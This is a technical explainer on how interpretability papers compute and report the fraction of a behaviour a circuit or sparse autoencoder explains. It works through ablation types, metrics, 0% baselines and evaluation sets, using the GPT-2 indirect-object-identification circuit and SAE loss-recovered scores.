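# How Interpretability Papers Report What Fraction of a Behaviour They Explain: Ablation Type, Metric, Baseline and Evaluation Distribution

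## What it means to say that an explanation accounts for 87% of a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by working out what its internal parts do. Much of it concerns language models, which take in a text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In a typical study, researchers pick one narrow behaviour, propose a small part of the model as its mechanism, and report how much of the behaviour that part reproduces on its own. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, achieve 87% of the full model's performance at a name-completion task. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the text stops where "Mary" should come next.

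An explained fraction is a number, usually a percentage, that researchers report as the share of a behaviour their explanation covers. To measure it, they must choose how to switch off the rest of the model, which output to score, what score counts as 0% and which sentences to use. Different choices can give the same 26 heads a different percentage.

### Circuits and ablation

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The main components of these layers are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at one position. Each component reads from a shared running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Any component can therefore affect any later one (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). Researchers draw the model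 as a graph in which the components are nodes and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one can feed the other. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that researchers propose as the part of the model that carries out a task.

The nodes can also be much smaller units, such as individual MLP neurons. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks each, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A circuit with "1% of the model" could therefore contain about 2 to 12 heads and MLP blocks, or about 2,300 to 3,500 neurons, depending on which units are counted.

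To see what a circuit does alone, the experimenter has to disable everything else in the model. They do this by ablation, which means overwriting a component's activations (the numbers it outputs during a run) with values that no longer carry their usual information. They can't simply remove the component, because later components still need some input from it. There are several types of ablation.

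| Ablation type | What replaces the activation | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component carries, constants included | Nothing |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of inputs | Whatever varies across that set | Whatever is constant across it |
| Resample | The activation from another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Whatever they share |
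| Noise | The activation from a run with random noise added to the vectors that represent the input tokens | An amount that depends on the noise level | The rest, in blurred form |
| Optimal | A learned constant that does the least damage | Everything specific to the current input | A value that suits the task's inputs on average |

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation rather than zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and zeroing gave noisy results in their experiments. A head's mean output can still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name. The team averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is a large part of the solution.

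Resample ablation can be more targeted. The experimenter writes a counterfactual input, an altered version of the prompt, and copies activations from it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" replace the landmark but keep the language and the type of question, while activations from an Italian version replace the language but keep the landmark. With noise, the experimenter cannot choose what to replace in this way, and if the noise level is slightly below the one in the original study, the model can recover the correct answer.

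Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much the choice of ablation can matter, using a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because it was compiled from a program. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are an "x". One edge in the model supplies only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation replaces the value with an identical one and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the value, which makes the edge appear essential. Both results are correct, but they depend on different definitions of what the task includes.

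In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish between the damage a replacement value does by deleting information the model needed and the damage it does by "spoofing" later components, which means feeding them misleading or inconsistent information. Only the damage from deletion measures how important the component was, so their method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to those of the full model. They tested single heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from a random other sentence, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 88.9% as much as using a matched counterfactual sentence. Matched sentences seem to cause little spoofing, but they share most of their tokens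 with the original and so can leak useful information about it.

However, a high score under a gentler ablation is not by itself evidence of a better circuit, because poor circuits also score well more easily. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes early experiments in which replacing activations with ones copied from other inputs made good scores substantially easier to get, but the resulting circuits looked unsatisfying on inspection. The paper settles on mean ablation, while acknowledging that this is a weaker test than replacing an activation with the full range of values it normally takes.

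### Metrics

Each run gives a probability for every possible next token, and the metric reduces these to one number. Logit difference is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It is zero when the two names tie and negative when the wrong name scores higher. Other studies use either the probability of the correct answer or accuracy, which is the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranks highest. KL divergence compares the full model's probabilities *p* with the circuit's probabilities *q* by summing *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens. It is 0 when the two agree and grows as they diverge.

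These metrics can give widely different scores for the same circuit. If a model has a logit difference of 4.0 and a circuit has one of 3.2, the circuit reaches 80% of the model's logit difference. If only the two names compete, the model gives the correct name a probability of 98.2% and the circuit gives it 96.1%, so the circuit reaches 98% of the model's probability. If every prompt looks like this one, both are always right, and the circuit reaches 100% of the model's accuracy.

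Accuracy is the least sensitive of the three metrics. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that, in two combinations of model and task, ablating a circuit shrank the logit margin but left accuracy essentially unchanged. Accuracy also can't show the effect of damage when it is already zero. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), GPT-2 small gets none of the 200 arithmetic problems right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy, though the log-probability of the correct answer can still fall.

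A different problem with probability is that it changes steeply with the logits in the middle of its range and hardly at all near the ends. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the same increase of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and found that the last token of the subject appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference, under both of the corruption methods they tried. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most, but caution that damage that flattens the model's output can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like an improvement.

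### From a score to a percentage

The 80% above took a logit difference of 0 to mean "nothing explained". That is a choice too. The general formula, for a metric *m*, is

f = (m(circuit) − m(0% reference)) / (m(model) − m(0% reference))

where the 0% reference is the run whose score counts as nothing explained. The result is usually called faithfulness, though that word also covers unscaled comparisons of circuit and model. With the model at 4.0 and the circuit at 3.2:

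| 0% reference | Calculation | Explained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 / 4.0 | 80% |
| 2.0 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 60% |
| −1.0 | 4.2 / 5.0 | 84% |

The circuit scores 0.8 below the model in every row, and only the distance between the reference and the model's score changes. A reference of 2.0 could occur if the ablated model still favours the right name, and one of −1.0 if the replacement activations come from sentences with the opposite answer.

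Published studies use different references for 0%. Wang and colleagues' 87% compares a gap of 0.46 with the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which puts 0% at a logit difference of 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model with every node in the graph mean-ablated, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also uses the fully ablated model. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) divides the circuit's probability for the correct token by the full model's, so 0% means a probability of zero. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) uses the full model, without ablation, on the counterfactual prompt. If that prompt were a perfect mirror image, with a logit difference of −4.0, the circuit in the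 example would score 90%.

*f* can be below 0 or above 1. Some components reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model. At a logit difference of 4.6, with a reference of 0, it would score 115%. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may look like a complete recovery. A circuit that does worse than the reference scores below 0%. With the reference at 2.0, a circuit at 1.5 scores −25%, although it still favours the right name.

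Reported scores sometimes fall below 0% or above 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, for one circuit and 0.07 for another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a score of −0.47 on indirect object identification, a name-completion task, for a GPT-2 circuit found on a different task, and 1.25 for a circuit in another model.

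When the metric is KL divergence, the fraction explained cannot exceed 1. The full model's divergence from itself is 0, so the formula reduces to 1 minus the circuit's divergence over the reference's, and neither divergence can be negative. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, KL divergence also counts differences unrelated to the task.

### Three meanings of "baseline"

A paper that names its "baseline" may still leave the 0% reference unstated, because researchers use the word for at least three things. It can mean the replacement value, which is the zeros or averages that replace the ablated components' activations. It can mean the 0% reference, which is a score. It can also mean a control, such as a random circuit of the same size, which shows what score to expect without the explanation.

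Arora and colleagues use "baseline" for the score of the fully ablated model, for the starting activation (zero or counterfactual) from which they estimate each neuron's importance, and for the methods they compare with their own. The "baseline circuit" of Wang and colleagues is a control, a simpler set of heads that they test alongside their own. The "random baselines" of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) are also controls, made up of 100 random sets of edges for each circuit. A control does not enter the formula for the explained fraction. If random circuits of the same size score 75%, an explained fraction of 80% is still 80%, but much less impressive.

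### The inputs behind the average

An explained fraction is nearly always an average over many prompts, and the evaluation distribution is the set of prompts averaged. That set depends on the sentence templates, the words that fill them and any rule for excluding examples.

Punzo and colleagues' study shows why the description should include the evaluation distribution. They looked for the circuit that distinguishes living agents from inanimate causes, using pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". A model passes a pair if it favours nouns for people after the first prompt and inanimate nouns after the second. GPT-2 passed 4,721 of 9,532 pairs, and the three larger models also passed about half. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs that model passed, so its accuracy on them was 100%. They then looked for the smallest circuit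 with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

Filtering like this is reasonable because a mechanism for a behaviour is hard to find where the behaviour is absent. The filter also keeps the formula's denominator positive for every pair. But the 85% then describes only the half of the data on which the model already does what the researchers expect, so it doesn't measure how the model handles animacy in general.

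To interpret an explained fraction, a reader therefore needs to know the ablation type, the metric, the baseline that counts as 0%, and the evaluation distribution, including any filters applied to it. Researchers can change these choices and measure how the fraction changes to test whether knowing all four is enough to compare one paper's 87% with another's 60%.

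## One circuit measured many ways: indirect object identification in GPT-2

The name-completion circuit found by Wang and colleagues is a good test case. Miller and colleagues call it the most studied circuit in any language model, and in 2024 they remeasured it under a range of settings, several of which seem minor.

### How Wang and colleagues arrived at 87%

The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the correct next word, "Mary", is the indirect object of the final clause. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100. Each template has an ABBA version, in which the correct name comes first (Mary, John, John, then Mary as the answer), and a BABA version, in which the repeated name comes first. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

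The proposed mechanism has three main steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred. S-Inhibition Heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that the Name Mover Heads pay to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, which together detect the repetition by a second route, and Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the correct name. Backup Name Mover Heads take over if the regular ones stop working. Ablating all three Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

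The 26 heads are 18% of the 144 in the model. However, the circuit includes each head only at particular positions in the sentence, such as the second "John" or the final word, so it contains just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. The team measured it as follows:

1. They filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These are the ABC prompts.
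2. They averaged each head's output over the ABC prompts, separately for every position and every template. A given position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another, so averaging across templates would have blurred the grammar as well as the names.
3. They ran the model on IOI prompts. The circuit's heads worked normally at their own positions, and the averages replaced the output of every head everywhere else.
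4. They averaged the resulting logit differences. The circuit reached 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

The MLP blocks ran normally throughout. Wang and colleagues assumed that the task mostly requires moving information between positions, which attention heads do. But they also found that the model cannot do the task at all when they ablate every MLP block after the first. The 87% therefore measures how well the 26 heads perform together with all the MLP blocks.

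The team did not treat the percentage as sufficient evidence. Their simpler comparison circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, or 97% on the same scale. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to test whether their scores stayed close. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the scores up to 3.09 apart.

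### The same circuit under other settings

Miller and colleagues changed the procedure in several ways. The circuit is the same in every row of the table.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the percentage |
|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads | Much higher, close to 150% |
| Use activations from single ABC prompts instead of averages | Lower (p = 0.00001 when ablating heads, not significant when ablating edges) |
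| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Test BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher with each increase |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

The first change matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but tested only the heads. Ablating only heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place. As Miller and colleagues point out, this includes connections from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads, which are not part of the circuit. Cutting these extra connections raised the score to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favours the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 does. This is a worse match to the model than 87%, because it is further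 from 100%. It is also more worrying, because testing specific edges at specific positions comes closest to testing the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed.

A reader commenting on Miller and colleagues' online post gave a simple mathematical explanation for the difference between mean and resample ablation. Let *x* be the activations inside the circuit, *y* the activations that replace everything else, and *f* the output of the model. Mean ablation computes *f*(*x*, E[*y*]), the output for the average replacement. Resampling from many prompts and averaging the outputs estimates E[*f*(*x*, *y*)]. The two would agree if *f* were linear in *y*, but a transformer is not linear. An activation from a single prompt also pushes the model towards the answer to that prompt, whereas an average mostly removes information.

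A circuit for recalling which sport a famous athlete plays shows this push most clearly. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was roughly 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. When they resampled from prompts about athletes in other sports, accuracy fell to 0% because the replacements carried a wrong answer. The circuit alone also scored 0% under resampling. This result does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

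Miller and colleagues found that respecting the specified token positions raised the score for the IOI circuit but sharply lowered it for the docstring circuit, which completes the documentation of a Python function. No standard correction could therefore convert a percentage measured one way into a percentage measured the other way.

The size of the averaging set directly affects the headline number. Miller and colleagues' paper puts the original set at around seven examples per template, and their post reports that about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect an oversight in the code, which divides the requested number of prompts among the templates. They hypothesize that an average over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards those wrong answers. If so, less noisy averages would have given a figure higher than 87%.

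### Single prompts and the order of averaging

Miller and colleagues also scored the circuit on individual prompts. Few scores were close to 100%, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples, and they recommend that researchers report the worst case as well as the average.

The outliers can exaggerate how far the circuit is from the model, because the model's own logit difference is the denominator. If it is 0.01 on some prompt and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000%, although the two differ by less than one logit. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used a metric without this denominator, the KL divergence between circuit and model under resample ablation, and looked for the inputs with the largest values. It also found that the IOI and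 docstring circuits fail to behave like the full model on some ordinary inputs from the original tasks, so the failures on single prompts are not just a product of dividing by small numbers.

The same denominator explains why the order of averaging matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided. The alternative is to divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Two invented prompts are enough to separate them:

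| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | |

Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. The first calculation is equivalent to a weighted average of the two percentages, with each prompt weighted in proportion to the model's logit difference. Prompt 1 has a weight of 4/4.5 and prompt 2 a weight of 0.5/4.5. The second calculation weights both prompts equally.

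A reviewer raised this point before the IOI paper was published, and Wang and colleagues replied that the two calculations agree because averaging is linear. Miller and colleagues show with an extreme case that this is wrong, since division is not linear. Suppose that the model's logit difference is always either 1 or −1, with an average of one billionth, and that the circuit's is always 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives one billion. The average of the ratios is one billionth, because each ratio equals the model's logit difference.

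The average of the ratios, which Miller and colleagues' post calls the more natural metric, does measure something more natural, how well the circuit does on a typical prompt, but one extreme prompt can distort it. In a set of 100 prompts, one prompt at 10,000% adds 100 percentage points to the result. A median would avoid this. Dividing the averages is more stable, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the example, the circuit is 1 too low on one prompt and 0.5 too high on the other, and the 89% reflects only the net shortfall.

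### Six choices, seven papers

To show differences like these, Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices. The table applies their scheme to Wang and colleagues' test and to Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced an algorithm for finding circuits.

| Choice | Examples of options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
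|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity: the units of the graph | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, sparse features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Component: what the ablation acts on | Nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Value: what replaces the activation | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified | All |
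| Direction | Remove the original signal, or restore it in a run on a corrupted prompt | Remove | Remove |
| Set: where the ablation applies | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The result expected of a good circuit depends on both direction and set. Removing the signal outside the circuit should preserve the model's performance, while removing it inside the circuit should make performance collapse. Starting from a corrupted prompt and restoring the original activations inside the circuit should bring the correct answer back. This last test is more lenient than the first, because the restored signal can travel from the circuit's components through connections that the circuit does not include.

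Miller and colleagues filled in the scheme for seven papers published between 2020 and 2023 and found no two alike, though some come close. By their account, Conmy and colleagues differ from Hanna and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 compares numbers, only in ablating edges rather than paths. The settings were apparently hard to reconstruct, since the table lists resample ablation for the study of athletes, while the accompanying post describes mean ablation.

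Two papers could also match on all six choices and still report different percentages for the same circuit. Miller and colleagues treat the metric as a separate choice, and half of the changes in their re-measurement (the order of the names, the size of the averaging set and the order of averaging) fall outside the six.

### A model with two correct circuits

Whether a circuit is correct can depend on how it is scored, so better measurement will not always settle the question. One example is the compiled model that tracks the letter "x". Its program, X-Proportion, computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so it turns the sequence y, x, z, x, w into 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. Conmy and colleagues used it to test their algorithm, ACDC, because the correct circuit in a compiled model is known in advance.

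ACDC works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the activation with one from a corrupted input and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. It did poorly on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence. Conmy and colleagues noted that it recovered the circuit perfectly when they replaced activations with zeros instead.

Miller and colleagues explain this by a mismatch in ablation types. The answer key came from zero ablation, so it included the edge that supplies only token positions. ACDC searched with resample ablation and deleted that edge, which lowered its score. When Miller and colleagues replaced the key with the edges needed under resample ablation, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly. Two other algorithms did too, but for those they also switched the search from nodes to edges. ACDC already searched over edges,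 so its improvement is the clearest evidence that the key was the problem.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a correct circuit on its own, because the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they suggested zero ablation if the experimenter wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name at all, and mean ablation if not. A reader objected that averages over ordinary web text would serve the first purpose as well as zeros, so "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless the averaged sentences are specified. They agreed that their wording had been imprecise and amended the claim to say that the ablation type and its reference sentences together define the task.

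This weakens a common test of circuit-finding algorithms, which measures how much of a published circuit they recover. If the published circuit was found with a different ablation from the one the algorithm uses, a low score may only show that the algorithm was solving a different task.

### How the advice changed

Two earlier guides warned that results depend on method, but mostly tried to identify the best one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting an IOI prompt: adding random noise to the repeated name, and swapping it for the other name in the sentence. The two methods identified different heads as important. On normal prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, the pattern was preserved with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, the attention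 was split 0.26 to 0.21 between the names, which suggests that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended swapping tokens whenever possible.

They also recommended logit difference over probability, because probability can hide components that work against the correct answer. After the swap, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The cut-off for calling such a head important was a drop of 0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to be detected. The probability metric missed one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, but logit difference detected it.

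Their guide also contains an early version of Miller and colleagues' conclusion. When they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, most methods missed two of the three Name Mover Heads, but when they corrupted the first two names, almost every method found all three. They advised researchers to try corrupting different tokens, since each choice traces different information.

Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that corrupting components and restoring them can identify different ones. If a component works only when both of its inputs, A and B, are intact, corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, so corrupting them one at a time finds both. Restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect, so restoring them one at a time finds neither. The results are reversed if A or B alone is enough, as with the Name Mover Heads and their backups. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommended narrow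 changes to the prompt when looking for components, and wide ones when confirming a finished circuit, so that the test varies everything in the hypothesis.

Heimersheim and Nanda expected the choice of metric to matter less when confirming a circuit, since the question is then close to yes or no and all metrics should agree. Miller and colleagues ran this kind of test, and their scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. They mostly varied the ablation rather than the metric, so their results don't directly contradict that expectation, but the range shows that confirming a circuit is far from a yes-or-no question.

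Miller and colleagues' advice is less prescriptive. They say a circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one that specifies token positions needs a test that distinguishes between positions. Beyond that, they often see no clearly correct method. They ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform.

### What later work adopted

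The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark adopts some of this advice. Mueller and colleagues fix a counterfactual input for each prompt, citing Miller and colleagues' view that this input largely defines the task. They also follow Zhang and Nanda in using logit difference.

Researchers have not settled on one ablation type. The benchmark uses resample ablation, Arora and colleagues and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* use mean ablation, and Li and Subramani use zero ablation. Arora and colleagues still divide one average by another, as Wang and colleagues did.

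More commonly, papers now test their own results under several ablations, often citing Miller and colleagues. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of fixed sets of heads by removing them and by copying activations in both directions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a method for finding backup heads on IOI in GPT-2 small, replacing activations with zeros, averages, resampled activations and random values. Across these replacements, the method scores between 0.941 and 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scores between 0.603 and 0.753. Sensitivity to the ablation therefore depends partly on the method being tested, and some findings about this circuit are stable. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, went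 furthest, using Miller and colleagues' software to run 15,840 combinations of settings on the same task and model.

Circuits can also fail these checks. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation but also reports how some of its docstring circuits perform under mean ablation. Accuracy drops to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, by contrast, their docstring circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. The rule of thumb that mean ablation is the gentler test therefore does not hold for every set of circuits.

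## Sparse autoencoders: the fraction of loss recovered

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads, but a single head, like a single neuron, can play many unrelated roles. To get units that are easier to interpret, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the model's activations as combinations of features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The rewritten activations are approximations, so papers on SAEs usually report what percentage of the original these activations preserve. As with circuits, the percentage can depend heavily on what counts as 0%.

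### Splicing an SAE into a model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic design. An encoder converts an activation *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *h*, and a decoder converts *h* back into an approximation *x̂*:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most entries of *h* to zero. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features, of which 20 to 1,000 are active on an average token.

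To test an SAE, the experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces *x* with *x̂* at the SAE's layer, and lets the later layers continue. This is a kind of ablation, because it removes whatever the SAE failed to capture. The experimenter then measures the model's cross-entropy loss, which a perfect SAE would leave unchanged. This loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

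### Two percentages for one SAE

Variance explained compares the activations themselves:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here *x̄* is the average activation, so an SAE that outputs *x̄* for every token scores 0%. Loss recovered compares the model's predictions instead:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

This is the faithfulness formula again, with loss as the metric and the model with that layer's activation ablated as the 0% reference.

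The two percentages can differ widely. Suppose that 99% of the variance in an activation lies along a direction that later layers don't use, and the other 1% lies along a direction that determines the next token. An SAE that reproduces only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but recovers none of the loss, while one that reproduces only the second explains 1% of the variance and recovers all of the loss.

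Real results show a milder version of this. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tested SAEs at four layers of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs explained 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance but raised the loss by only 1.1% to 2.1%. The paper's transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input, explained 67.1% to 81.7% of the variance at the same layers and raised the loss by 0.5% at each.

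Variance explained measures how much of the activation the features describe, while loss recovered measures how much the model's predictions depend on what the features leave out. Neither measures whether a person can understand the features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features, only one active at a time, could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly. Such an SAE would give each activation its own feature, so it would score 100% on both measures without explaining anything.

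### The same loss as 96.7% or 90%

Suppose that a model has a loss of 3.0 and that splicing in an SAE raises it to 3.3.

| 0% reference | Ablated loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 12 | 8.7 / 9 | 96.7% |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 2.7 / 3 | 90% |

The SAE and the damage are the same in both rows. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8, so a loss of 12 is worse than random guessing. Zeroing the activation in this example therefore also misleads the later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

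With zero ablation as the baseline, an SAE can also score well while doing very little. If the decoder's constant term *b_D* equals the average activation, an SAE with no active features gives the same loss as mean ablation, 6. This empty SAE recovers (12 − 6) / 9, or 67%, of the loss measured against zero ablation, but 0% measured against mean ablation.

When two papers use different references, comparing their recovered fractions can rank their SAEs in the wrong order. A second SAE with a spliced loss of 3.2 is better than the first, but its 93.3% recovered against mean ablation looks worse than the first SAE's 96.7% against zero ablation.

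Karvonen and colleagues use zero ablation, so scores that follow their definition share a reference, but the wider literature has no such rule. In their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow three replacements when computing the ablated loss: zeros, the mean, or random noise that matches the layer's statistics. Two papers could follow the review and, using different replacements, report 96.7% and 90% for the same SAE. Barez and colleagues also warn that this ratio, like a circuit's faithfulness, can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. They suggest a bounded version, which would remove the extreme values but still depend on the reference.

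Short definitions often omit the ablated run used as the reference. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses SAEBench's measure under the name "CE Loss Score" and defines it as how well the reconstruction preserves next-token accuracy. This definition doesn't mention an ablated run, and it refers to accuracy, which is a different metric from loss.

### Avoiding the ratio

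The simplest alternative is to report the increase in loss, which here is 0.3, or 10% of the original loss. This requires no ablated run and can be interpreted directly. An increase of 0.3 means that the model gives the correct next token about 26% less probability than before, in the geometric mean, because e^−0.3 is about 0.74. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports its results this way.

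However, the raw increase in loss makes SAEs look better than they are at layers that matter little. If zeroing a component raises the loss by only 0.05, an SAE that outputs all zeros raises it by the same small amount. The fraction of loss recovered was designed to catch this case and correctly gives that SAE 0%. A paper that reports the original, spliced and ablated losses lets readers calculate both numbers and see how severe the ablation was.

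A paper can also report how much training compute a smaller model would need to reach the spliced loss. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so a seemingly small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a loss 10% higher would correspond to 1.1^−20, or about 15% of the original compute. The SAE that recovered 96.7% of the loss would then have reduced the model to the level of one trained with about a seventh of the compute. This estimate depends on the assumed curve, and with an exponent of −0.1 it would be 39%.

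### Whether a higher percentage means better features

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers judged new SAE designs by how well the SAEs reconstruct activations at a given number of active features. The benchmark scores SAEs on eight metrics, including loss recovered, whether a single feature can identify a known concept, and whether removing a few features removes one concept without disturbing others. The team tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B.

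Loss recovered generally rose with the size of the dictionary (the SAE's full set of features), and reconstruction improved with the number of features active at once. Readers therefore can't learn much about a method's quality from a percentage reported without those two numbers. Larger dictionaries also made most designs worse at separating concepts. In the clearest mismatch, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, reconstructed activations less well than two leading designs but scored best on five of the eight metrics, especially with 40 to 200 active features. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient.

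*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same pattern in artificial data, where the true features are known. Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best despite poor variance explained, while Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but matched the features poorly. This support is valuable because some of SAEBench's own metrics may be unreliable. Two of the five metrics that favour Matryoshka SAEs measure the effect of ablating small sets of features, and both failed three reliability checks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

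### Explained fractions in circuit tracing

An SAE normally replaces the activations at one layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced every MLP block at once, using cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

Small errors add up when every block is approximated. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, yet the model built from it had the same most likely token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. That figure also depends on the evaluation distribution, because the team kept only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial continuations.

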